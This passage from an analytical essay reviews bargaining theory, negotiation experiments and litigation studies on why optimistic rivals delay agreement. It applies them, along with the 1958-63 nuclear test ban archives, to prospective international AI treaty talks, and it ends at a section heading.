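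A wide choice of demands shortens the wait more reliably. Abreu and Gul found that if stubborn parties are rare and a side could plausibly insist on almost any share, both sides choose nearly compatible demands and lose almost nothing. Long delays occur only if stubborn parties are fairly likely or there are few positions that a side can credibly refuse to leave. The second condition might well hold for an AI treaty. A government can easily insist on having no foreign inspectors in its data centres, but it would not be believed if it claimed that some arbitrary intermediate number was the most it could accept.

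In the models of open optimism, a side's share depends on who makes the next offer. Abreu and Gul found that this hardly matters when neither side knows what the other expects, as long as both can make offers often. Their result assumes that stubborn parties never accept less than they demand. A party that demands 60% might accept anything above 48%, and the order of offers could then affect the outcome again.

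Zhao (2021), in the master's thesis *Bargaining with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, gives each side a private signal, such as an intelligence report on the other government's resolve, instead of exact knowledge of how likely the other is to be stubborn. A side with a discouraging report expects a stubborn opponent and yields early. A side with an encouraging report expects the other to concede, and starts to yield only after every flexible opponent with a discouraging report would have done so. Neither side knows which report the other has, so each may wait for a concession from an opponent who is just as confident. In this model, delay can persist even when stubborn parties are very rare. Sides that expect more accurate reports also tend to open with higher demands, so better intelligence could make an AI negotiation harder to settle. The results are only suggestive because this is student work,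 but the model covers the case in which each government expects the other to give way.

### Long-lasting agreements

A treaty usually divides benefits that arrive every year, and how long it will last affects how hard the parties bargain. Fearon drew attention to this in his 1998 model of bargaining and enforcement.

In the earlier example of his expected delay, a state gets 0.6 a year from one deal and 0.4 from the other, and loses 0.1 a year without an agreement. Each year it waits, it therefore loses 0.5: the 0.4 it gives up by not conceding, plus the 0.1. If the other side concedes, the state gains an extra 0.2 a year for as long as the deal lasts. At a discount rate of 10%, that gain is worth 2 today, so a 25% yearly chance of a concession is enough to keep the state waiting. At 5%, the gain is worth 4 and a 12.5% chance is enough, so halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay.

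This conflicts with a well-known argument for optimism about international cooperation. Since the early 1980s, political scientists such as Robert Axelrod have argued that states cooperate more readily when they place a high value on later dealings (a long *shadow of the future*), because a state that cheats now loses more later. Fearon agreed that this makes a deal easier to enforce, but argued that it also makes states slower to settle on one. Applying his two formulas to the same treaty shows both effects. The last column of the table is for the state with the smaller share, and assumes that cheating yields 5 a year until the other side responds.

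| Yearly discount rate | Expected wait for a concession | Longest detection lag that the deal survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 years | About 2 years |
| 10% | 2 years | About 1 year |
| 30% | 8 months | About 4 months |

The last row could describe AI. If the states discount the future at 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that new technology will make the treaty worthless, they behave roughly as if the rate were 30%. At that rate they have less reason to hold out, but they need to catch violations within months. If they believe the first treaty will fix the ranking of AI powers for decades, they belong in the first row.

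Tingley noted that most earlier work, including most experiments, had found that a long future goes with more efficient outcomes, whereas his own model of shifting bargaining strength implies that it goes with less efficient ones. Both results can hold if the experiments mainly tested whether people would keep to a cooperative arrangement that was obvious from the start.

Fearon's war of attrition has no stubborn parties, so it has many equilibria, and in some of them one side yields on the first day because everyone expects it to. His formula for the expected wait therefore applies only if nothing in the two states' history suggests who should give way. Adding stubborn parties, as Abreu and Gul do, leaves a single equilibrium, in which the probabilities that each side is stubborn determine who gives way first.

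### Uncertainty about what the other side knows

A government may also be unsure what its opponent knows about it. *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005) studies this with a seller who repeatedly names a price to a buyer. The item costs the seller nothing, and the buyer values it at either a high or a low amount, so both know there is a gain from trade.

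Economists had already shown that there is little delay if only the buyer's value is secret. When the seller can make offers frequently, its price quickly falls to the lowest value the buyer might have. A buyer with a high value knows this and will not pay much more, so the seller has no reason to prolong the talks.

Feinberg and Skrzypacz then let the seller have a secret too. It may or may not have discovered that the buyer's value is high, and the buyer doesn't know whether it has. Suppose that the two values are 100 and 40, and that three situations are equally likely:

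- The buyer's value is high and the seller knows it.
- The buyer's value is high and the seller doesn't know it.
- The buyer's value is low and the seller doesn't know the value.

An uninformed seller thus puts the chance of a high value at one half, and a high-value buyer puts the chance that the seller is uninformed at one half. If there were no delay, an informed seller would get about 100. An uninformed seller could briefly imitate an informed one and then drop the price to 40, getting 100 from a high-value buyer and 40 from a low-value one, or 70 on average. A high-value buyer could also refuse for a short while. Half the time the seller would be uninformed and would soon drop the price to 40, leaving the buyer a gain of 60, so the buyer would expect at least 30. Weighted by how often each case occurs, these amounts add up to 100. The item is worth only 80 on average, so there must be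 some delay.

In treaty talks, for example, B may badly need limits on AI because it is falling behind. A may have learned this from an intercepted report, or it may only be guessing. If A knows, it can hold out for harsh terms. If it doesn't, it can make the same demand and hope B infers that A knows. B holds out in case A is bluffing. The dispute is over what A has found out, but because both delegations look confident, an observer might think they are optimistic about the race.

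The delay occurs only if the seller might be *certain* that the value is high. If the better-informed seller is only 99% sure, the delay vanishes when offers are frequent, because the buyer knows that even that seller would soon cut its price after a refusal. The proof also excludes some equilibria, such as ones in which the buyer concludes from any high price that the seller is uninformed. Intelligence agencies seldom deliver certainty, so this model probably explains few long deadlocks by itself. But it does show that uncertainty about what another party knows can stop a deal even when uncertainty about its needs would not.

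Delay can arise even when neither side has private information about payoffs. Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, attributed it to *second-order optimism*, in which bargainers hold back good offers early on for fear of raising the other side's hopes about what it can get later. The delay therefore depends on how A expects a generous offer to change B's hopes, and A need not be optimistic itself.

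A game with three dates shows how such delay can arise. A makes the first and third offers, B makes the second, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. In the benchmark, A would take everything at the third date, so B must leave A 0.9 at the second and keeps 0.1, which is worth 0.09 today. A therefore opens by offering B 0.09, and B accepts. The outcome changes if A thinks a good opening offer would backfire. If A offered B 0.15, B might conclude that A is worried and would accept as little as 0.8 at the next date. B would then expect 0.2, worth 0.18 today, and refuse. So A opens with a demand that B is sure to reject, waits for B to offer 0.9 at the second date, and accepts. A's share is worth 0.81 today and B's is worth 0.09, so both would have been better off if A had offered B 0.15 at the start and B had accepted.

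Friedenberg imposed two strict conditions on the parties. They are certain how the negotiation will go and become uncertain only after a surprise move. They are also rational, and each continues to believe that the other is rational and holds the same belief about it, for as long as the other's moves permit. Delay is still possible, but she showed that in the three-date game it requires the parties to regard some beliefs as impossible. If every possible belief is open to them, they agree on the first day, as in the benchmark. Her explanation therefore seems best suited to negotiators with shared habits, such as diplomats who all understand that nobody opens with a real offer.

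In *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"* (2019), Friedenberg also argues against using stubbornness to explain delay between parties with a long relationship. A party that has seen the other concede knows that it was able to do so. To suspect it of being stubborn now, the party must think that this ability has shrunk. Governments also work hard to learn what incentives the other side's negotiators face. Her examples include nations that repeatedly renegotiate property or immigration. The argument should apply to the United States and China, which have decades of concessions to study. It is weaker if leaders have changed, or if one side sees AI as too important to treat like earlier disputes.

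### Whether rational rivals can both be optimistic

All these models leave open whether two rational governments with a common prior can both be too hopeful about the race itself. Aumann's theorem seems to rule this out only if their estimates are common knowledge.

Suppose that four situations are equally likely, and that A will lead in the first and fourth and B in the other two. A knows from its intelligence whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B knows only whether it is the fourth. If the situation is in fact the first, A puts its own chance of leading at 1/2. B can rule out only the fourth, so it puts A's chance at 1/3 and its own at 2/3. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 7/6, so optimism is 1/6. In the two-date game with δ at 0.9, this is enough to prevent a deal, because A wants 0.45 and B wants 0.60, which add up to more than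 the 1 available.

Each side even knows the other's estimate. A can rule out the fourth situation, so it knows that B's estimate is 2/3. B knows that A's estimate would be 1/2 whichever report A received. But B cannot tell whether A knows B's estimate, because if A's report had pointed to the last two situations, A would have been unsure whether B's estimate was 2/3 or 0. The estimates are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ without contradicting Aumann's theorem.

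Suppose both sides announce their estimates honestly. B says 2/3, from which A learns that the situation is not the fourth. If A's report had pointed to the last two, A would now know that it was the third and would lower its estimate of its own chance to 0. A instead repeats 1/2, so B can infer that the situation is one of the first two and lowers its own estimate to 1/2. After these two statements, the sides agree. But A would also like to say 1/2 in the third situation, to get better terms, so B has little reason to believe it. Rivals can therefore talk and still disagree, even though the theorem is correct.

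Fey and Ramsay (2007) try to avoid the problem of lying by looking at what states do. In their setting, two states share a prior, each receives private information, and either can prevent war by choosing a settlement. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 20, so fighting leaves 60 to share and a settlement leaves 100. Averaged over all the situations in which both would fight, at least one side must get less from war than from settling. That side's choice to fight makes a difference only when the other side fights too, so it should base its choice on those situations. It would then do better to settle after receiving at least some of the information that had led it to fight. The two sides therefore cannot both choose war in equilibrium, however encouraging their private information is.

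Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar replied in 2011, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. They kept the assumptions of a common prior and rational states, but rejected the premise that either state can secure peace alone, because a settlement requires both states to agree and either one can start a war. They used the standard model in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights.

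With the same prize and costs, suppose that B knows whether it is strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak. To satisfy a strong B, A would have to offer 60 and keep 40. If A instead offers next to nothing, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which gives A about 75 on average, so A takes the risk. When B is in fact strong, A puts its own chance of winning at 65% just before making the offer, and B puts its own at 80%. A therefore values war at 45 and B values it at 60, which total more than the prize.

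It is debatable whether this is *mutual* optimism. B knows its own strength and has made no mistake. When B refuses, A learns that B is strong and is no longer optimistic. If A could then make another offer, it would offer 60 and avoid war. Slantchev and Tarar are right that Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on who can impose a settlement. But war occurs in Slantchev and Tarar's own model because A can't make a second offer, so much of Fey and Ramsay's point about learning from an opponent's behaviour still holds.

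Scholars such as Smith and Stam reject a different premise, the common prior. In their view, a government may learn from a rival's willingness to fight only that the rival reads the same facts differently, which is no reason for the government to change its own estimate.

The argument carries over only partly to treaty talks. Slantchev and Tarar's objection applies fully, because either government can block a treaty. But refusing a draft is less final than starting a war, since A can revise its offer the following week. If B's only secret is its strength, the seller's price in Feinberg and Skrzypacz's simpler case suggests that A's terms will improve quickly until every kind of B would accept them. Private information about who is ahead could therefore explain a failed summit, but hardly a deadlock of several years between governments that can exchange drafts at any time. It would explain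 more if each new offer took many months to prepare. Otherwise, explaining a long delay requires another factor, such as possible stubbornness, doubt about what the other side knows, or differing priors.

### What the models predict

The models disagree about what negotiators should offer and what should surprise them, and also about when they should agree.

| Model | Offers during the delay | What the sides do not foresee | Time of agreement |
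|---|---|---|---|
| Open optimism before a deadline | No offer can satisfy both | Who will have the upper hand at the end | Just before a firm deadline |
| Open optimism with learning | No offer can satisfy both until they have learned enough | The terms | A date that both can calculate |
| War of attrition | Two demands that stay the same | Who will yield, and when | The first day, or a random date later |
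| Doubt about what the other knows | A high demand that may suddenly drop | Whether the demand was a bluff | A random date, even if offers are frequent |
| Second-order optimism | Poor offers first, good ones later | Nothing, unless someone makes a surprise move | Late, as both expect |

**Offers.** In Abreu and Gul's model, the final terms are one side's opening demand. Many treaties fall somewhere between the opening positions, which counts against the simplest version of that model. This evidence is weaker if the compromise combines separate issues, on each of which one side gave in completely. Feinberg and Skrzypacz constructed an equilibrium in which the informed seller raises the price after each refusal. An uninformed seller may do the same for a time, then give up and ask only for the buyer's lowest possible value. A government whose demands harden during a deadlock and then collapse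 would fit this pattern. A war of attrition and second-order optimism both predict that a generous offer will make the other side ask for more. Models of open optimism give no reason to expect this, because in them a side's offers reveal nothing about the future balance of power.

Surprise at the length of the talks would count against open optimism, since both sides foresee the delay in Yildiz's models. In a war of attrition, officials know the odds but cannot predict when one side will concede. Records showing that both governments foresaw a long wait would not establish open optimism, because the parties in Friedenberg's model foresee the delay too. The officials' reasons for expecting the delay would have to distinguish the two. Officials who wrote "we will be stronger after the next election" were optimistic about the balance of power, while officials who wrote "if we offer this now,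 they will only hold out for more" were worried about what the other side hoped to get.

An uncertain deadline distinguishes the models better than a fixed one. With frequent offers, it removes the delay in the simpler model of open optimism. But when Jack Fanning, whose 2016 work Zhao reviews, added a random deadline to a model with stubborn parties, many deals still came shortly before it. Frequent offers remove the waste in Ortner's model of open optimism, but not in a war of attrition. In the war of attrition with demands of 60%, the chance that one side yields in the next month is about the same after a year of deadlock as after a week. With open optimism and learning, the chance of a deal is zero until the settlement date, when it jumps to one.

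## Experiments and settlement records that measured negotiators' beliefs

In the models, delay results from what each side expects, or from what it thinks the other expects. Records of real negotiations seldom include either. In a laboratory, an experimenter can ask both sides for their forecasts before they negotiate and then see whether they reach an agreement.

### A lawsuit in which both sides read the same file

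Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, staged a mock lawsuit, based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One subject played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had the same file. A judge who had also read it had decided that the driver should pay $30,560, but the subjects did not know this figure.

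*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the rules and payments. Before negotiating, each subject guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and named the settlement a neutral person would consider fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes both submitted a bid, and if the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If they didn't, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000 per side, and after the sixth failed bid the judge's award applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, so a pair that never settled lost $5 between them.

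Some subjects learned which side they were on before they read the case file. Others learned it after they had read the file and made their guesses, just before the bargaining began. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the second group showed no *self-serving bias*, the tendency to judge the case in one's own favor, and settled more successfully. Autor adds that when subjects learned their side seems to make no further difference to settlement once one accounts for the gap between the two sides' guesses.

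Earlier experiments had shown only that pairs with a wide gap between their guesses settled less often. The guesses might not have caused those failures, since combative people might guess high and also refuse to compromise. In this experiment, the participants who learned their side early were randomly chosen, so temperament can't explain the difference between the two versions.

The 1997 experiment used the same case with 98 business students, whose results counted toward a course grade instead of earning them cash. In the 26 pairs who learned their roles first and received no further help, the motorcyclists predicted an award $21,783 higher than the drivers did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

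These results bear on the dispute over whether rational rivals can hold different priors. The two sides had the same information and knew it, so private information cannot explain why they disagreed. They disagreed because they were randomly assigned to opposite sides, which is a poor reason to hold different probabilities. Yildiz defended differing priors as reasonable judgments about events without precedent, but the experiments are evidence that disagreement can also have a less reasonable source. A negotiator who knew about it would have good reason to doubt their own forecast.

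### Whether the gap was wide enough to prevent a deal

Suppose the motorcyclist expects the judge to award $60,000 and the driver expects $20,000. If the judge decides, each also pays $25,000 in fees, so the motorcyclist expects to keep $35,000 and the driver expects to lose $45,000. Both should prefer any settlement between those amounts over going to the judge. In general, at the first bid, some settlement suits both sides whenever their guesses differ by less than $50,000.

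Across the whole 1997 experiment, the guesses differed by $6,562 on average in the 39 pairs who settled and by $41,800 in the 10 who did not. A pair whose guesses differed by $41,800 could have settled at the start on terms that both sides would have preferred to the judge's award. But each missed bid used up $10,000 of the fees that an agreement would have saved, so after one missed bid no settlement could have met that condition.

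Two sides who knew each other's guesses should have foreseen this and settled at once. The subjects did not, which suggests that they misjudged each other. Someone who has read the file and thinks the case is plainly worth $60,000 may expect an opponent with the same file to agree, and bid accordingly. This is only an inference, because the experimenters did not ask the subjects what they thought the other side had guessed. Some of the ten pairs may also have had guesses more than $50,000 apart, and ordinary haggling, with an ambitious first bid from each side, could also have prevented a settlement in the first round.

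In another version, the experimenters told the subjects about the bias before they bargained. Babcock and colleagues report that the subjects then expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves, much like the parties in Yildiz's models. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the rate of settlement. However, it gave subjects only a general suspicion that the other side was overconfident, not knowledge of what it would insist on, so this version does not test what would happen if beliefs were common knowledge.

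### Remedies

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested a milder kind of warning on law students in classes held between 2016 and 2019. In groups of three, 391 students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One student in each group argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as judge. Afterward, each student predicted how the real Court would rule.

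More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. The share among the judges was in between. In most classes, the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. The gap was no wider in the one class that had known for five days. For half of the students in the last two semesters, Spamann added a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect.

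Spamann also points out that when nobody knows the true odds, no single forecast can be shown to be biased. But if the forecasts of two randomly chosen groups differ, at least one group must be wrong, and possibly only one. Likewise, if A and B disagree about who will lead in AI, their disagreement does not show which of them is overconfident.

The students kept their views after the argument ended, when they had nothing left to win. Spamann takes this as a sign that the bias does not depend on a motive to distort the facts. The result fits better with the idea that people who build a case come to see the evidence as a coherent story in its favor. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) similarly concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. Officials who spend months writing their government's negotiating position would be exposed to this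 bias even if they were trying to be honest.

A more demanding exercise in the 1997 experiment worked much better. Before bargaining, 23 pairs read a note on how disputants often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, and each subject had to list the weaknesses of their own.

| | No exercise (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist's guess minus driver's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
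| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of bidding rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The exercise worked by changing each side's view of its own case. Neither side saw the other's list, so the exercise gave them no new information about their opponent's beliefs.

The exercise removed most of the average gap, but individual pairs still disagreed a good deal. The reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation of the gap was about $29,000 among pairs who did the exercise, compared with about $20,000 among the others. Yet among the pairs who did it, those with a wide gap no longer took more time to settle. If optimism about the award were the only cause of delay, the motorcyclists who still expected a far larger award than their opponents did should have held out. Perhaps listing weaknesses also made people less certain of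 their guesses, or less convinced that they deserved to win. With 23 pairs and only one failure to settle, the experiment is too small to tell.

The evidence that professionals predict outcomes better than students is poor. Babcock, Farber and colleagues (1995), in *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, found that only subjects whose roles were familiar from long experience were too optimistic about the likely result. Spamann cites work by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues in which practicing lawyers' predictions favored their own side. But lawyers can choose their cases, so some of them may have taken clients they already expected to win.

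Babcock and colleagues argued that experience would help only if a negotiator went to trial many times, did worse than expected and blamed their own judgment instead of the judges. A government bargaining over advanced AI has even less chance to learn this way.

### Confidence about the past

Confidence can also prevent agreement when failure leaves both sides with nothing, unlike in the lawsuit, where an optimistic side expected a good outcome if the talks failed. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) had 190 people take a general knowledge quiz, which was easy for half of them and hard for the rest. People tend to think they have outperformed others on an easy test and underperformed on a hard one, because they forget that everyone else found it equally easy or hard. The experimenters then paired them at random. Pairs whose combined performance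 was good had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and other pairs had 20. If a pair didn't agree within ten minutes, both people got nothing.

Before bargaining, each person estimated their own rank and their partner's. They then learned which of the two had done better, though not by how much. About 15% of the pairs who took the easy quiz failed to agree, compared with 4% of those who took the hard one. All the failures after the easy quiz came from pairs bargaining over the smaller sum, 28% of whom failed to agree. When the sum was large, every overconfident pair agreed, and most divided it equally.

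The percentages come from small numbers, about seven failures against two, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who is sure of having done well, and then hears that the pair did badly, will tend to blame the partner and feel entitled to more than half. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had already connected such feelings to delay. Its subjects bargained under the threat of a strike that cost both sides money, and their views of a fair outcome tended to favor themselves. According to Colzani and Santos-Pinto, the subjects' biased attention to the information affected how long the strike lasted.

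Models of open optimism, in which a side refuses because it expects more later, do not easily explain this kind of delay. A person who refuses an offer because it seems insulting may not expect a better one. In AI talks, a government that believes its own laboratories made most of the discoveries might reject equal limits as insulting, whatever it expects from the race. Colzani and Santos-Pinto recorded beliefs about the partner's performance but not about the partner's confidence, so their experiment does not show whether the people who refused knew that their partners felt equally entitled.

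### Imitating stubborn opponents

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible negotiators pretend to be stubborn ones. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, recreated that model in the laboratory by introducing players committed to fixed demands. Other subjects imitated these players, as the theory predicts, but some instead opened with a demand low enough to satisfy a stubborn opponent.

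The theory's quantitative predictions fitted less well. Embrey and colleagues found that subjects made aggressive demands more often, and stayed in conflict longer, than the theory predicts. In the theory, each side concedes just often enough to make waiting worthwhile for the other. Subjects who kept waiting for slower opponents may therefore have expected them to concede sooner than they did, which would be a mistake about the opponent rather than the surplus.

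The aggressive openings could account for part of the extra delay, since higher demands lengthen the wait even in the theory. Some subjects may also have simply disliked losing. The experiment is good evidence that people imitate stubbornness when they know that stubborn players exist. Embrey and colleagues thought the model most useful where the reason for stubborn behavior is well established. A legal ban on accepting foreign inspectors would be such a reason, and a stronger one than a minister's declaration that the draft is unacceptable.

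### Teachers' pay

Laboratory subjects bargain for small sums over problems they first saw an hour earlier. *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, 1996) instead examined real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Such negotiations often depend on what comparable districts pay. The researchers surveyed both sides about which districts they considered comparable, and combined the answers with data on salaries and strikes.

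Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein predicted that teachers' unions would pick better-paying districts as comparisons than school boards did, and that strikes would be more common where the two sides' lists differed more in salary. They found support for both predictions. The study links a measured difference of opinion to strikes outside the laboratory.

Autor gives several reasons for caution. A negotiator may name a rich or a poor district for tactical reasons, even in a survey. A third factor, such as a history of bad relations, may cause both the different lists and the strikes. The lists also show what each side thinks is fair, which may differ from what it expects to get. And since unions and boards use such comparisons as arguments, each probably knew roughly which districts the other would name. If so, the strikes would be an example of disagreement that persists even when each side knows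 the other's view, but two lists alone can't establish that.

### Inferring optimism when nobody asked

Most settlement records contain no survey of the parties' beliefs, but researchers can infer those beliefs from what the parties did if they assume a model. For example, suppose a patient sues a doctor, a win in court is worth 100, and a trial costs each side 10. If the patient thinks the chance of winning is 60%, the patient will accept any settlement above 50. If the doctor puts the patient's chance at 50%, the doctor will pay up to 60, and the case settles between 50 and 60. If the doctor puts it at 30%, the doctor will pay at most 40, and the case goes to trial.

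In this example, the parties settle whenever the patient's estimate exceeds the doctor's by no more than 20 percentage points, so the settlement rate shows how often the gap is that small. The amounts patients accept are a clue to which side is optimistic, because payments close to 100 would suggest that doctors expected to lose, and payments close to zero would suggest that patients did.

Merlo and Tang (2019) developed a much more careful version of this reasoning in a study of medical malpractice that shares its main title, *Bargaining with Optimism*, with Yildiz's survey. They estimated both sides' beliefs from the probability of settlement and the distribution of accepted payments. Their data cover 6,405 Florida cases from 1984 to 1999, according to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019). Merlo and Tang explain that Florida law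 requires the attorneys to attend a settlement conference with a court-appointed mediator. This makes Florida a good setting because every dispute has at least one formal opportunity to settle.

The estimates showed that patients were more optimistic when the injury was more severe and that doctors were more pessimistic. The doctors' loss of confidence outweighed the patients' gain, so joint optimism fell as severity rose. Higher stakes therefore did not make the two sides harder to reconcile. This may not hold in AI negotiations, because both sides can see that an injury is severe, but negotiators usually can't see the state of a rival's AI program. The estimates also imply that a legal cap on total compensation would make settlement more likely and reduce the amounts patients accept.

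A serious limitation of the method is that it assumes the parties fail to settle because they are optimistic, and then measures how optimistic they must have been. If a doctor went to trial because they privately knew the treatment had been sound, the calculation would count that knowledge as optimism. Payments and court outcomes also don't show whether the patient knew how confident the doctor was.

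Colzani and Santos-Pinto describe two studies that tried to tell the explanations apart. Waldfogel (1998) used records of civil lawsuits to compare optimism with private information on one side, and found more support for optimism. Farmer and colleagues (2004) reached a similar conclusion from salary arbitration in Major League Baseball, where an arbitrator must choose either the player's figure or the club's. These results favor optimism only over the simplest alternative, in which one side has private information. Theories in which both sides have private information, or in which each may be pretending to be stubborn, are harder to exclude.

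### What offers reveal

A record of every offer contains more information than a record of final payments. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues collected such records from seven settings, including online retail, used cars, injury insurance claims and international trade tariffs. In all seven, people favored offers halfway between the two most recent ones.

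This finding fits poorly with Abreu and Gul's model, in which offering a compromise hurts a side as much as giving in. People in very different settings keep making halfway offers, so they presumably don't expect to lose that much by doing so. The tariff talks make the finding relevant to governments too. It is less clear that it applies to a dispute over inspectors in data centres, where there may be no halfway point.

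Keniston and colleagues showed that rational parties who each have private information could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that negotiators are following a norm of fairness. Whatever its cause, the pattern makes it harder to infer negotiators' beliefs from their offers. A side that expects its opponent to meet it halfway gains by opening with an extreme demand, which a historian could easily mistake for confidence.

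### Students, litigants and software as substitutes for states

A student in the mock lawsuit had one afternoon, one file and one opponent, whereas a government has years, an intelligence service and many officials who disagree with each other. These differences could make a government's forecasts better or worse. Rival ministries may expose a weak forecast, but they may also all have the same reason to believe it. The experiments are most useful for showing that a cause can produce delay, because participants are exposed to it at random, but they are a poor guide to how much of the delay in a treaty negotiation that cause explains.

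Litigants face real stakes, but a court will eventually impose a decision if they don't settle, and no court will do this for A and B. Lawsuits also usually settle. Babcock and colleagues cite estimates that only about 5% of the disputes that enter the American courts end in a trial, so litigants' optimism seldom prevents a deal permanently. This may be because trials are expensive and have a fixed date, while waiting for an AI treaty need not involve a large expense or a deadline.

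Experiments that use language models in place of student subjects could help test whether a bargaining theory is coherent and which beliefs matter most in it, but they would provide little evidence about what officials in Washington or Beijing believe. Before every offer, an experimenter could ask each model for its forecast and for its estimate of the other side's forecast, which the experiments with people mostly did not ask for. The experimenter could also run the same negotiation thousands of times, changing only one belief. But two copies of a model were trained on the same text, so they begin with something close to a common prior unless the experimenter's instructions give them different beliefs. Any optimism would then come from those instructions. A model also loses nothing from delay, and the forecast it states may have little to do with the offer it makes next.

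## Archives of nuclear and conventional arms control talks

Governments rarely let researchers question their negotiators while arms control talks are under way. But some governments later release the telegrams, instructions and minutes, so historians can compare what officials offered in public with what they expected in private. The record of the nuclear test ban talks is unusually full. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) contains sixty-five declassified documents, and the US State Department has printed many more.

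### A dispute over the number of inspections

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their nuclear tests in 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. The main obstacle was underground testing. Fallout reveals a test in the atmosphere, but a distant underground explosion could not always be distinguished from an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors, while Soviet officials feared that the inspectors would spy.

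The number of inspections the Soviet government offered rose and fell. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (March 1963), it proposed three a year from 1959 to 1961. It resumed testing in August 1961 and refused all inspections in November. On August 15, 1962, Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation in Geneva, discussed the problem in his hotel room with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the State Department's report of that evening, *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, Kuznetsov called the question entirely political and turned down an offer to send American scientists to Moscow. The Americans reported that they now felt sure neither side misunderstood the other, and that the Soviet refusal was unlikely to change. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reversed the refusal four months later.

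The two sides also discussed better long-distance instruments, which within a few years might make the Americans more willing to do without inspections. A Soviet government that expected this had a reason to wait, much like the parties in Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade*, although the new evidence would have been about seismology rather than which side would have the stronger bargaining position.

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the American figure was based on one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had claimed that no more than 60 of these tremors occurred each year, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the United States was prepared to limit inspections to 20, for 100 tremors. Research on detection then allowed Dean to lower the figure to between eight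 and ten.

If 5 of a year's 60 unidentified tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have about a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, seven about 47% and ten about 61%. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious sites. Dean added that a quota of two or three would in effect be a quota of one, because the United States could never risk using up its last inspection.

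This arithmetic did not make eight inspections acceptable and seven unacceptable, so there was room to bargain. But Khrushchev offered two or three inspections as a political concession, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the papers of the Johnson presidency. His figure did not come from a ratio, so data about tremors gave him no reason to raise it. Detection statistics may likewise fail to persuade a government that regards inspectors in its data centres as spies.

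### What Dean told Kuznetsov

Dean and Kuznetsov met twice in New York soon after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The two American accounts of these meetings differ. One is Dean's letter of February 1963. The other is a statement that William Foster, the director of the disarmament agency, made in Geneva that March. The State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* reproduces Foster's statement.

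| Meeting | Dean's account | Foster's account |
|---|---|---|
| October 30 | Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would do, and Dean replied "emphatically no" | Kuznetsov rejected all inspections; Dean said that the United States had a small number in mind, but gave no figure |
| November 7 | Kuznetsov read out a demand for at most two or three; Dean asked for eight to ten | Kuznetsov read out a position that excluded all inspections; Dean said that eight to ten might be acceptable |

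In both accounts, Dean never proposed fewer than eight inspections. But Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December that Dean had spoken of two to four, and Kuznetsov told the Geneva conference in February that Dean had accepted three.

An honest mistake is possible, because several numbers came up on November 7. Foster's statement mentions two monitoring stations for the quiet center of the Soviet Union and eight for the earthquake zones, with "only very few inspections" in the quiet areas. Dean also maintained that only two of his eight to ten inspections had to be in those areas, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and he pointed out that there had been no interpreter. A listener could have thought the offer was "two" or "very few". On October 30 Dean had spoken of "a small number", which a Soviet official probably took to mean the two or three that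 his own government had in mind.

But after the November meeting, a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev asked Dean's aide, Alexander Akalovsky, to confirm the figures, and repeated "eight to ten" back to him. If Foster's account is right, the Soviet mission in New York had the correct number six weeks before Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy. Either the number did not reach Khrushchev, or he preferred the vaguer remark from October, or he knew the correct number and was trying to hold the Americans to an offer they had never made.

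### The letters between Khrushchev and Kennedy

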